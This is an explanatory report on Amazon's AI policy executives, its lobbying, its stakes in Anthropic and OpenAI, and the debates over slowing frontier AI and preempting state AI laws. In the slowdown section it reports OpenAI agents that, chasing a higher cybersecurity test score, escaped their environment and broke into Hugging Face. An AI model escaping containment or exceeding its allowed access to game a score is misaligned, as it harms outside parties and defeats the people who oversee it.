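# Amazon's Policy and Legal Leaders on AI Regulation

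## Who speaks for Amazon on AI policy, and what the company has at stake

Amazon is an American retail and cloud computing company with headquarters in Seattle and in Arlington, Virginia. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing power to AI developers. The company also builds its own AI models, sells access to other firms' models and owns shares in two of the leading AI laboratories. A small group of executives tells legislators what Amazon wants from AI law. David Zapolsky, the chief legal officer, has also run public policy since 2023. Jay Carney, a former press secretary to President Obama, previously held that job. Brian Huseman, a vice president, has led policy work in the Americas.

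Much of the American argument is about who makes the rules. Companies that want one set of rules instead of fifty ask Congress for preemption, which means a federal law would override state laws on the same subject. People also disagree about how strict the rules should be. Risk-based regulation imposes duties in proportion to the harm a use of AI could do, so software that screens job applicants would face more of them than software that sorts holiday photographs. Where no law exists yet, companies often make voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that carry no legal penalty of their own.

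### Carney and the Rekognition dispute

Carney started at Amazon on 2 March 2015, after nearly two decades at *Time* magazine and more than three years as White House press secretary. Amazon created a department for him that combined its public policy and public relations teams, whose heads now reported to him (Huddleston, 2015, *Amazon just hired Obama's former press secretary Jay Carney*).

*Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession* (Legum and Crosby, 2026) gives the least flattering account of Carney's work at Amazon. It relies on internal Amazon documents that Reuters obtained in 2021, in which Carney's mission included defeating restrictions on AI and on biometric technologies (those that identify people by face, voice or fingerprint). In Washington state, lobbyists for Amazon and other firms persuaded lawmakers to insert substitute language into a biometrics bill, often word for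 word. The final version exempted voice recordings, which spared the Alexa voice assistant, and an internal document predicted "little, if any, direct impact on Amazon's practices". Carney also expanded the lobbying across the country, from at least 62 registered lobbyists in 27 states in 2014 to at least 180 in 44 states by 2020. The article is a polemic, but its most damaging lines come from Amazon's own documents.

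The main public fight over AI in those years concerned Rekognition, an AWS service that compares a face in a picture with a database of faces and returns possible matches, each with a confidence score. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published records of Amazon's dealings with police in Orlando and in Washington County, Oregon. That July the ACLU ran photographs of every member of Congress against 25,000 arrest photographs, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for police work. This was a fair criticism of the test, but police departments could also use the default.

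A second piece of evidence came in January 2019, when *Actionable Auditing*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, found that Amazon's software got the gender wrong for about 31% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men in its sample. Amazon replied, correctly, that guessing a gender and matching a face are different tasks, but this did not show how well the matching worked across skin tones.

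Michael Punke, then the head of policy for AWS, published Amazon's proposals for a face-recognition law the following month. He wanted police to follow existing civil rights law, have a person review any match, use the 99% threshold when identifying someone and be open about how they used the technology. He also wanted notices in public or commercial places where cameras were used with face recognition. In September 2019 Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told reporters that the policy team was drafting face-recognition rules. Jacob Snow of the ACLU criticized the effort, saying that companies facing demands for strong privacy protection tend to propose weak rules of their own.

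The 2019 proposals may conflict less than they seem to with the Reuters documents, in which the same department's job was to defeat restrictions. All of Punke's rules would have left Amazon free to sell Rekognition to the police, which the ACLU wanted to stop.

On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of the service and said it hoped Congress would pass rules in that time. Groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using it. Congress passed nothing, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice. The ACLU welcomed the move but wanted the pause made permanent and applied to Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, which had partnerships with police departments. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future called the pause a public relations stunt. That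 seems too strong, since Amazon went on to extend it, but Greer had a point, because Amazon chose the terms and the exceptions and could end the pause whenever it liked.

### Zapolsky, Huseman and the present teams

Carney left for Airbnb at the end of August 2022. Axios' *Jay Carney to join Airbnb* first reported the move. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, so he left Amazon before the current wave of AI bills began. In September 2026, the investment firm SV Angel hired him to run an initiative on national AI policy, but he no longer speaks for Amazon.

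Andy Jassy, who had succeeded Bezos as chief executive, divided up Carney's job. In a message that GeekWire obtained, he had Huseman, Punke and Susan Pointer, the vice president for international policy, report for the time being to Zapolsky, then general counsel. Communications went to Jassy. Two former employees told Paris Martineau of The Information that the search for a new policy chief would focus on outsiders and that the new chief would not run communications. Communications did stay separate, but the policy job went to an insider. Zapolsky, who had been at Amazon for more than twenty years, took over global public policy in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Splits C-Suite General Counsel, Corporate Secretary Jobs* (2024).

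Zapolsky is a litigator by training. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's biography, *David Zapolsky*, he prosecuted sex crimes and domestic violence in Brooklyn, then practised in New York and Seattle before joining Amazon in 1999. He became general counsel in 2012. An older Amazon leadership list gives his title as senior vice president for global public policy and general counsel. VectorShift's *Board & Leadership* dates his present title, Chief Global Affairs and Legal Officer, to February 2025, but this third-party page deserves some caution because it also says he joined Amazon in 2002. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Chief Legal Officer Pay Dips Without Biannual Stock Award* (2026) describes him as leading both departments in April 2026, and Amazon's latest leadership list, from around mid-2026, gives the same title.

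Zapolsky's job covers legal work, public policy, government relations, compliance and regulatory affairs, according to the Chamber's description. The effects of combining these roles can only be inferred from that description. The people who lobby over a bill and the people who would have to comply with it answer to the same boss, so the cost of compliance and the risk of lawsuits probably shape Amazon's position early on. A general counsel also has a reason to keep public statements narrow, because a regulator or a plaintiff may later quote them against the company. Carney's department combined policy with public relations, which would tend to put more weight on telling a good story. The combined job may also be too big for one person. A source told Bloomberg Law that Amazon moved the post of corporate secretary from Zapolsky to another lawyer, Mark Hoffman, in January 2024 to lighten Zapolsky's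 load.

Zapolsky's published work is consistent with his being a cautious speaker. The articles under his name on Amazon's press page for him, dated 2024 to 2026, are about investment in India, the European single market and housing in Washington state. The speaking engagements listed there include a talk on responsible AI in May 2024 and one on faster AI adoption at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

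Huseman worked as a regulator before he went into industry. He was a trial attorney at the Justice Department, then moved in 2001 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, where he became chief of staff to the chairman. He spent nearly four years at the chipmaker Intel and joined Amazon in 2012. According to his Aspen Ideas biography, *Brian Huseman*, he leads policy teams across North and South America, including those for all federal, state and local policy in the United States. By 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed him as Vice President, Public Policy and Community Engagement, with economic development added to his duties.

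That addition looks useful now that Amazon needs local consent for its data centres. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon pledges $1B to data center communities* that in October 2026 the company promised more than $1 billion over five years for the places that host them. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said at the time that local opposition threatened the country's lead in AI.

Job notices give some idea of the policy staff below these leaders. One, from January 2026, is for Amazon's *Senior Manager, Public Policy* (2026), who leads the company's work with Republicans in Congress. Another post, in the Americas team, covers state policy on trucks, aircraft and drones. AWS has a separate AI policy unit, and the notice for its *Principal, AWS Global AI Public Policy, AWS Global AI/ML Policy* is for someone to lobby directly, work through trade associations and deal with international AI summits.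 A legislator may therefore hear from one person representing Amazon as a cloud supplier and another representing it as an employer or carrier.

Jassy ranks above the policy staff and speaks for the whole company. His call to officials in June 2026 later became part of the dispute over who judges whether a model is safe. Garman speaks for the cloud business, and Steve Schmidt, the chief security officer, is the natural person to speak about rules on cyberattacks or stolen models. When the heads of several AI laboratories called for slower development in September 2026, Amazon's first public answer came from an unnamed spokesperson, according to the Chinese report *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (李, 2026). The spokesperson rejected the idea of a choice between progress and safety and did not join the call for a slowdown.

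### What Amazon stands to gain or lose

Amazon's own models are so far the smallest part of its stake in AI policy. Peter DeSantis, who runs its work on AI models and chips, told CNBC in June 2026 that the company's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work, and that he hoped to change this within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). A law that covered only frontier models, the most capable of their time, might not have applied to Amazon's Nova models that summer, depending on where legislators set the threshold, but it would apply to them if DeSantis succeeds. The European Union's basic duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, apply whether or not a model is at the frontier.

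Amazon's financial stake in AI policy lies mostly in its cloud business, AWS. AWS had sales of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39% from a year earlier, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Jassy expects capital spending of $220 billion this year, most of it for AI data centres, up from $128 billion in 2025. Spending has exceeded the cash coming in, with free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September. Rules on land, power and water for data centres directly affect this business, as do export controls, which limit the supply of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

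Amazon also sells access to other companies' models through Bedrock, which has hundreds of thousands of customers. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) named OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 among the recent additions. The AI part of AWS and the chip business had each passed an annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $25 billion. A government order that held back another company's model would remove a product from Bedrock, even though Amazon had no part in making it. Amazon would also care a good deal about whether a law places duties on a model's developer, its reseller or the customer who uses it.

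Regulation also affects Amazon's own use of AI. Hundreds of millions of customers use its new Alexa features, its shopping assistant can buy things automatically, and warehouse workers direct robots in ordinary speech. *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* (Galetti, 2026) describes how Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, wrote 100,000 lines of code with AI tools. Privacy and consumer law apply to Alexa and the shopping assistant, and employment law would apply to any use of AI to hire, rank or dismiss staff. Some rules apply only to a particular industry. For example, Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, needed an exemption from the federal road safety regulator before it could charge for rides.

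The investments have become very large very quickly. Lichtenberg (2026) calculated in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic when it went public in November 2026, a stake worth about $161 billion at the offer price. Amazon had paid about $18 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) notes that another $15 billion remained available under a financing agreement. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its share to 23.6% if it converted them all. In the second quarter, Amazon's non-operating income, most of it from Anthropic, was $53.4 billion before tax, nearly twice its operating income.

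Amazon has also invested $50 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 5%, according to Lee (2026) in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*. It had made $35 billion of that conditional on milestones such as a stock market listing, but paid in full even though OpenAI had met none of them, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. Amazon declined to comment on the size of the stake.

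Almost any rule that slows the leading laboratories would lower the value of these holdings, but competition law threatens them more directly. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the FTC, said in November 2026 that the stakes create the kind of deep conflicts regulators had worried about. Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no vote, however, so it has no say at shareholder meetings over when Anthropic releases a model.

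Amazon also has conflicting interests. A delay to the next Claude would reduce Bedrock sales and probably hurt Amazon's share price, but it would give Nova time to catch up. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036 whether or not it uses the computers, so a delay would threaten that income only if the delay left Anthropic unable to pay.

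## What Amazon argues, and what its critics answer

### Regulating uses, one field at a time

Amazon made its fullest case for the AI law it wants in a post about keeping American leadership in AI. The post probably dates from early 2024, because it mentions Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and still calls Amazon's coding tool CodeWhisperer, a name the company dropped in April 2024. The post is best read as the company's position, though Zapolsky was making much the same case in person.

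In February 2024 he told a technology industry summit that lawmakers should start by spelling out "the bad thing you're trying to stop" and then work backward to the rules and voluntary practices that would prevent it, according to TechTarget's *Amazon weighs in on AI regulation*. He counted decisions about health, safety and civil rights as high-risk because they could profoundly change someone's life. He was wary of going much further, arguing that people do not yet understand the AI of the future and that a law against its possible dangers might also block uses that would save lives.

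On this view, a program that helps a bank decide who gets a mortgage needs rules, because a biased one could deny people a home, but a program that predicts when a factory machine will break down does not. Amazon lists cheaper upkeep of industrial equipment among the benefits of AI. However, one language model can do both jobs, and a law about uses would then put most of the duties on the bank. That suits Amazon, which sells models, though the bank also knows far more than Amazon about how it treats applicants.

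Amazon also wants sector-specific regulation, with separate rules for each field instead of one law for all AI. It argues that targeted rules can address real risks without burdening harmless uses. The medical device regulator would oversee software that reads X-rays, while software that helps farmers raise crop yields would need no AI approval. Amazon could have strengthened its argument by adding that an agency with decades of experience regulating medical devices already knows how they fail.

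Amazon wants Congress and federal agencies to regulate AI. It pointed to the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures that year and warned of a patchwork of rules. A lender in thirty states would prefer one rule for its mortgage software, and a maker of factory software would want to be sure that no state law covered its product by accident. This argument later became part of the debate over a state-law moratorium, a proposed federal ban on states enforcing their own AI laws for a fixed number of years. The preference for federal rules conflicts somewhat with Amazon's call for separate rules in each field. American states regulate insurance and license doctors, so a strict field-by-field approach would leave them a lot of AI law to write.

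Abroad, Amazon wanted the United States to promote its approach together with Japan, the United Kingdom and Australia, which it said already regulated by sector. Similar rules would let companies sell the X-ray and crop software in Tokyo and London without rebuilding it for each country. Amazon offered this as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all" law. It did not name the European Union, which was then completing its AI Act. That law is also risk-based, so the phrase does little to distinguish it from Amazon's approach. The AI Act differs mainly in covering every sector and putting duties on general-purpose models whatever people use them for.

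At the February summit, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, also argued for regulating uses of AI and warned that China would innovate if America did not. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of the House, expected companies to do much of the work while Congress remained "dysfunctional", but said regulation would still be needed.

### Promises and penalties

Amazon published a second post in late July 2024, this time by Zapolsky, a year after the company joined the White House's voluntary commitments. He called for global alignment on responsible AI. He wrote that every company that builds or uses AI should commit to deploying it responsibly and be open about how it does so, and that companies and governments should share what they learn about safety. As evidence of good faith, he cited the invisible watermarks that Amazon puts into generated images and its AI Service Cards, which tell customers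 about the limits of a service. He described public fears about AI as "understandable yet still largely abstract".

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety law, replied within days. In *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'* (2024), it agreed that the world needs such policies and praised the watermarks, but objected to the word "commit". The group argued that a company can easily call a published statement a commitment, but shareholders generally reward executives for profits, and a promise without a penalty gives executives little reason to put safety first when the two conflict. This argument would apply to any large listed company, even one with sincere managers, and the group did not single Amazon out as unusually risky.

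The group therefore wanted Congress to legislate minimum safety standards, with real financial consequences for companies that did not meet them. It said Amazon's experts should help design the standards, but no company should be "the sole judge in its own case". Outside evaluators would check whether companies met the standards, and the government could order those that did not to make their systems safer. A Senate committee had just approved two bills, the VET AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, that would make such evaluations available. The Center for AI Policy wanted a further law requiring every large developer of advanced AI to use them.

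Part of this criticism is a little unfair to Amazon. The company wrote in its earlier post that regulation should require others to develop AI responsibly, so it did not oppose legal requirements in principle. But Amazon did not explain in either post what the law should require of a model's developer or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Amazon has done some of what its critics asked on outside evaluation. Two firms, PRISM and ActiveFence, tested its Nova Premier model, and ActiveFence described its part as a blind stress test under realistic threats. Amazon reported that the tests gave it confidence in the model's guardrails. Amazon Science's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety* also calls the results a "point-in-time snapshot" and admits that no system can guarantee perfect safety. Such tests can find faults that the company missed, but they do not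 meet the Center for AI Policy's main demand, because an evaluator working with Amazon cannot stop a release if the company disagrees with the findings.

Some of the pressure comes from Amazon's own staff. More than 1,000 employees have signed the *AI Open Letter* from AECJ, a climate campaign group of Amazon employees. The letter, addressed to Jassy and the senior leadership team, demands a more responsible rollout of AI. AECJ also has over 4,000 supporters outside the company.

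### From regulators to customers and back

In June 2025, while Congress was debating the state-law moratorium, Schmidt, the chief security officer, took a harder line than Zapolsky had. He told Bloomberg News that regulation of any kind "tends to retard progress" and that Amazon preferred to let industry work out the right standards, with customers driving them. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Security Chief Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation* (2025) placed him among officials at several big technology companies who wanted fewer rules.

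Schmidt's view makes sense for cloud security, where a customer who would suffer from a breach has good reason to ask hard questions before buying. It works less well when someone other than the customer is at risk. A bank may be happy with mortgage software that wrongly rejects a few good applicants, and those applicants have no contract with Amazon through which to complain. Zapolsky's 2024 approach covered them, since he had included civil rights among the things lawmakers should protect.

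One interview by a security chief is limited evidence, but Zapolsky's own topics in this period were mostly about putting AI to use. Around the UN General Assembly in September 2025, he discussed how responsible AI and Project Kuiper, Amazon's satellite internet network, could help with global problems. His talk on faster adoption followed in February 2026. In March 2026 Amazon was still promoting his older theme of cooperation with governments and "global interoperability", meaning rules that fit together across borders. It also listed eight priorities for responsible AI, including the ability to monitor and steer a system's behaviour.

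### The slowdown debate

By then the argument was moving from the uses of AI to the models themselves. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Clark told CNN that the industry was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, Quartz (2026) reported. That summer, OpenAI agents trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach led Altman to pause OpenAI's model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

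The episode poses a problem for a policy based on how AI is used. No bank or hospital had put the agents to a risky use, and no sector's regulator oversaw them. A lawmaker following Zapolsky's advice could name this harm now, but only because it has already happened.

Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it became necessary. They asked the government because a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and hardly reduces the danger. Each laboratory may therefore keep going even if it wants everyone to slow down, which is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. A sincere promise from one company does not solve this, because the others need a way to check that everyone has slowed down, or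 a government that can make them do so.

Amodei went further on 12 September. He wanted models to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, and he expected progress to "still seem fast". Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. The head of Microsoft did too, according to 李.

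One answer to Zapolsky's warning about regulating what does not yet exist is that legislatures move slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If Congress needs years to pass a law and models change greatly in months, a legislature that waits until it fully understands a danger will probably act too late. Zapolsky's worry remains, because a law written early may target the wrong thing. Whether to wait depends on how bad the harm could be and whether anyone could undo it. Waiting is sensible for a flawed shopping assistant but much less so for agents that can break into other companies' computers.

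The heads of Nvidia and Meta disagreed with Amodei. Both said companies should assess and control their own risks, 李 reported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). There is a good case for this view. The engineers who built a model know it better than any inspector, and every month of delay postpones any good the model would do. A slowdown among American companies might also give China the lead. The Treasury replied to the laboratories that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. President Trump called the safety fears a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president.

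The weakness in letting a company judge its own model is that any delay hurts the company, while a mistake may hurt others, as it did Hugging Face. But self-interest doesn't show who is right, since both sides have it. Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, and most of the laboratories calling for one are already ahead.

Amazon joined the AI safety debate on 17 September. A spokesperson, identified as Tom Parnell in a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, said that models "should be released when they're ready and safe to use", which would require rigorous testing and strong safeguards. He added that the industry would work with government on the right protections. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) also quotes the company warning of "risks if that doesn't happen collectively".

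Amazon falls somewhere between the two camps. Its talk of collective action and government is closer to Amodei's position than to that of Huang, who would leave each company to itself. But Amodei wants to slow the improvement of models, while Amazon spoke only about their release. A laboratory could follow Amazon's advice and keep training stronger models for its own use. That leaves a gap, because an agent can also do damage while its developer is still testing it.

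How far Amazon is from the slowdown camp depends on how long its "rigorous testing" would take, and the company gave no figure. A week of testing would make little difference, but six months would delay every new model by that long, whatever Amazon called it.

The statement was also a change from 2024, when Zapolsky wanted lawmakers to start from a harmful use. Amazon was now setting a condition for the model itself, before anyone had used it. The change was limited, because Amazon had already accepted testing before release as one of its White House commitments in 2023, but now it was publicly holding the whole industry to that standard.

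### Garman and the emergency brake

Two months later Garman, the head of AWS, argued in a blog post that safety is mainly a matter of engineering. He wrote that drivers rely mainly on steering, suspension and ordinary brakes working together, rather than on the emergency brake, and that AI systems should be designed the same way. An AI agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. Developers should stress-test these controls and monitor their models continuously, according to Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI safety*.

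This is very good advice for a company that uses agents. Suppose an agent that handles invoices misreads an instruction. If it cannot delete records or send money, the mistake stays small even if nobody notices in time to shut the agent down. The principle comes naturally to a cloud company, which has to keep its customers' programs apart without knowing what each one does.

Garman's argument is a weaker answer to Clark and Amodei. His emergency brake stops a system that is already running, while Clark wants a brake on the development of more powerful ones. Limits on permissions also work only as long as the agent cannot get around them, and OpenAI's agents did get out of their intended environment. Garman would presumably reply that OpenAI needed better containment. That may be right, but somebody then has to decide whether the containment is good enough for the next model, which may be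 better at escaping it.

Garman's view of a pause is unclear. Bensinger reports his warning that "hype" about safety can distract leaders from building better software, followed by a remark about halting production of new models even though others release theirs without proper testing. Garman may have meant that a halt is one of the distractions, or that a responsible company should sometimes accept one. The first reading fits the rest of his argument better. *'Get the foundation right'* (Moore, 2026) reports that Garman also urged companies to be bold in deploying AI, which would benefit AWS.

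Garman wrote in the post that trust "isn't built by making promises about our intentions". The Center for AI Policy had told Zapolsky nearly the same thing in 2024, but it wanted laws and inspectors to replace promises, while Garman wants better engineering.

### Who writes the rules, and who judges a model

Amazon and its critics are closer on who should write the rules than their tone suggests. Amazon wants federal rules that industry helps to shape, and the Center for AI Policy also wanted Congress to act with the companies' advice. Schmidt would have left more of the rule-writing to industry. The disagreement over state legislation is sharper. OpenAI favours mandatory national safety requirements but still supports some state legislation, according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. Amazon has argued since 2024 that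 AI policy should be federal.

They disagree more about who should judge whether a model is safe. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have offices, badges and company laptops inside the laboratories, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to this. This access alone would not let the evaluators stop a release. The Center for AI Policy wanted the government to have the power to step in. Huang would leave the decision to the company. Amazon wants models to be "ready and safe" but has not made clear who should decide when they are.

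Garman's comparison with cars offers one possible answer. In the United States, the federal government writes the standards for brakes, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator can order a recall. Amazon's public statements are broadly consistent with this arrangement. It would not satisfy the Center for AI Policy, which wanted outsiders to do the testing, or Amodei, who wants outsiders inside AI companies while models are still being developed.

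## Who should write the rules: federal and state AI bills

Amazon wants Congress to write the country's AI rules, but Congress has been slow to act and the states have gone ahead. By June 2025 they had passed dozens of AI laws, on subjects from deepfakes to algorithmic discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). For many Americans, these state laws are the only binding rules written specifically for AI, though older laws on fraud and civil rights also apply to uses of AI.

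### One standard or fifty

The main argument for a national standard is the cost of complying with different state laws. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. One state might demand a yearly check for bias, another might require a notice to every applicant, and a third might define such software so vaguely that the company can't tell whether the law covers it. The company would have to build several versions or follow the strictest law everywhere, which in effect lets one legislature make policy for the whole country. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, argued that a national standard would help smaller companies. This is plausible, since a large company can spread its legal costs over many more customers.

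Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, argues for letting states regulate AI, writing for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. She grants that small firms may be right to worry about cost, but thinks large firms would gain at least as much from blocking state laws, because those laws limit how freely they can deploy their systems. Her better argument is that nobody yet knows the best way to regulate AI. Utah lets companies test products under light supervision, while Colorado and California have passed broader laws on transparency and oversight. Congress could later copy whatever works. She also blames the industry for some of the patchwork of state laws, since technology companies opposed federal privacy bills that would have replaced many state privacy laws.

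Alvarez would accept a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further, as the Clean Air Act does. More than a dozen states have adopted California's stricter vehicle standards under that act. But a minimum would not give companies what they are asking for, because each state could still add its own duties. So both sides could support "federal standards" and still disagree about whether states may go beyond them.

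Both sides also had less experience to draw on than their arguments suggest. Few of the state protections had taken effect by November 2025, as Alvarez points out. The burden on companies and the protection for residents were therefore both partly hypothetical.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to H.R. 1, President Trump's tax and spending bill. ITPro's *A decade-long ban on AI laws is a "terrible idea"* quotes the clause, which would stop states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it.

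The moratorium would have benefited companies much more than a national standard would have. Preemption normally replaces state rules with a federal one, but the moratorium would only have stopped the states, so firms would have gone from fifty possible sets of duties to none. Supporters presented it as a way to stay ahead of China, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called it the "correct small government position". Sacks also wanted a moderate federal regime, but the moratorium did not require Congress to create one.

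The definitions were also so broad that they could have covered almost any software that helps make a decision. States could keep laws that "facilitate" AI but not laws that "regulate" it, and many laws do both. Alvarez gives the example of a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to images made with AI. The House version exempted criminal laws, but the Senate version did not and might have blocked Utah from enforcing that law.

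In the Senate, Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority as long as its provisions are about the budget, so Ted Cruz, the senator in charge of the measure, tied it to federal broadband grants. The bill added $500 million to the grants, but Alvarez thought the revised wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion programme at risk. A state might have had to choose between its deepfake law and money for rural internet. Cruz also tried to reassure critics by stating that states could still pass "tech-neutral" laws, such as general consumer protection.

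The moratorium drew opposition from the right as well as the left. Officials in all fifty states criticized it, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation. In a letter, 140 organizations warned that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and remain unaccountable to lawmakers. Marsha Blackburn, who had argued in 2024 for regulating uses of AI, objected that the moratorium would undo Tennessee's protection for musicians. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then turned against it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

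That vote is good evidence that this text had lost, but it shows little about how senators would vote on a narrower one. Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Alvarez, who opposed the measure, attributes its failure to the drafting and the reconciliation rules and does not think that nearly every senator rejects a ban on state AI laws.

### Amazon's part in the fight

No Amazon executive seems to have endorsed the moratorium by name. Steve Schmidt's June 2025 complaint about regulation is consistent with support for the moratorium, but it was not about state laws in particular. Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, was more direct, publicly warning against "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security".

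The most direct evidence is a June 2025 Financial Times report, citing unnamed sources, that lobbyists for the big technology companies were pressing the Senate for the ten-year ban. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, a summary of that report, names Amazon and Google among those companies. If the sources were right, Amazon's own lobbyists pushed for the moratorium, but an outsider cannot check what they asked for or whether they would have accepted less.

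Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs the trade association INCOMPAS, lobbied for the proposed ban on behalf of members that include Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google. He called it "the right policy at the right time for American leadership". His lobbying doesn't prove that Amazon asked for the ban, because INCOMPAS also represents smaller data, energy and infrastructure companies, and members sometimes disagree with their association.

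Still, Amazon can't fully separate itself from its associations' lobbying. Bloomberg Government found that companies had largely left the lobbying on the moratorium to groups such as INCOMPAS and the Chamber of Commerce. In an earlier letter, *Response to Letter to Jeff Bezos on RD Expensing*, which Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published, Brian Huseman wrote more generally that Amazon pays trade associations and other groups, many of which "engage in indirect lobbying on behalf of the company".

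Federal law requires Amazon to disclose its lobbying spending and subjects, but its filing for April to June 2025 adds little about the moratorium. The *Lobbying Report* (2025), published by the U.S. Senate, lists H.R. 1, the bill that carried the moratorium, only under taxes, where Amazon named nineteen lobbyists. The entries on AI cover safety, research and cybersecurity, and do not mention a ban on state laws.

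Companies use the form to report which bills and agencies they lobbied on and who did the lobbying. It has no space for which side they took, so companies on opposite sides of the moratorium could file identical reports. Amazon also had a reason unrelated to the moratorium to care about H.R. 1, because the bill changed how companies deduct their research costs, the subject of Huseman's letter. The filing therefore doesn't show whether Amazon lobbied for the moratorium, against it, or not on it at all.

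Amazon probably wanted the moratorium, given the Financial Times report and the company's general preference for federal rules. It let others make the case publicly, which would have been sensible for a company that needs goodwill in many states. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested, opposed the moratorium that June as too blunt, which put him at odds with an association lobbying in Amazon's name.

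### From the executive order to a new Congress

Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for other technology companies, had predicted before the Senate vote that some version of the moratorium would appear in any serious AI bill. By August 2025 the industry was preparing to try again. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) named OpenAI, Meta and Google among the companies pushing the White House and Congress. It mentioned Amazon as a member of the trade association Chamber of Progress, whose director of state government relations, Kouri Marshall, said lawmakers should be "inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state".

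House Republicans then tried and failed to put the ban into the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a plan for Congress. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the states kept their laws unless a judge or Congress decided otherwise. Amazon does not appear to have taken a public position on the order.

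In a four-page framework released on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The plan was narrower than the moratorium. States could still enforce laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers, and they could decide how their own agencies use AI. They would also keep control of zoning, which matters to Amazon because a state or town could still refuse a data centre.

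NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, applauded the framework. Patrick Hedger, NetChoice's director of policy, credited the internet's growth to light regulation and said that winning in AI would take a similar approach. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the framework "a hollow document" whose only tough and binding provision blocks state laws. That criticism is a bit too broad, given the exceptions, but Weissman was right that the plan was far more definite about restricting states than about what companies should do.

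On 4 March, Amazon had signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge with Google, Meta, Microsoft and three others. The pledge is meant to keep the cost of powering data centres off household bills. The framework asked Congress to protect residential customers in line with that pledge and to speed up federal permits for AI infrastructure. Amazon spoke in its own name about electricity, where it needs public consent to build, while NetChoice praised preemption.

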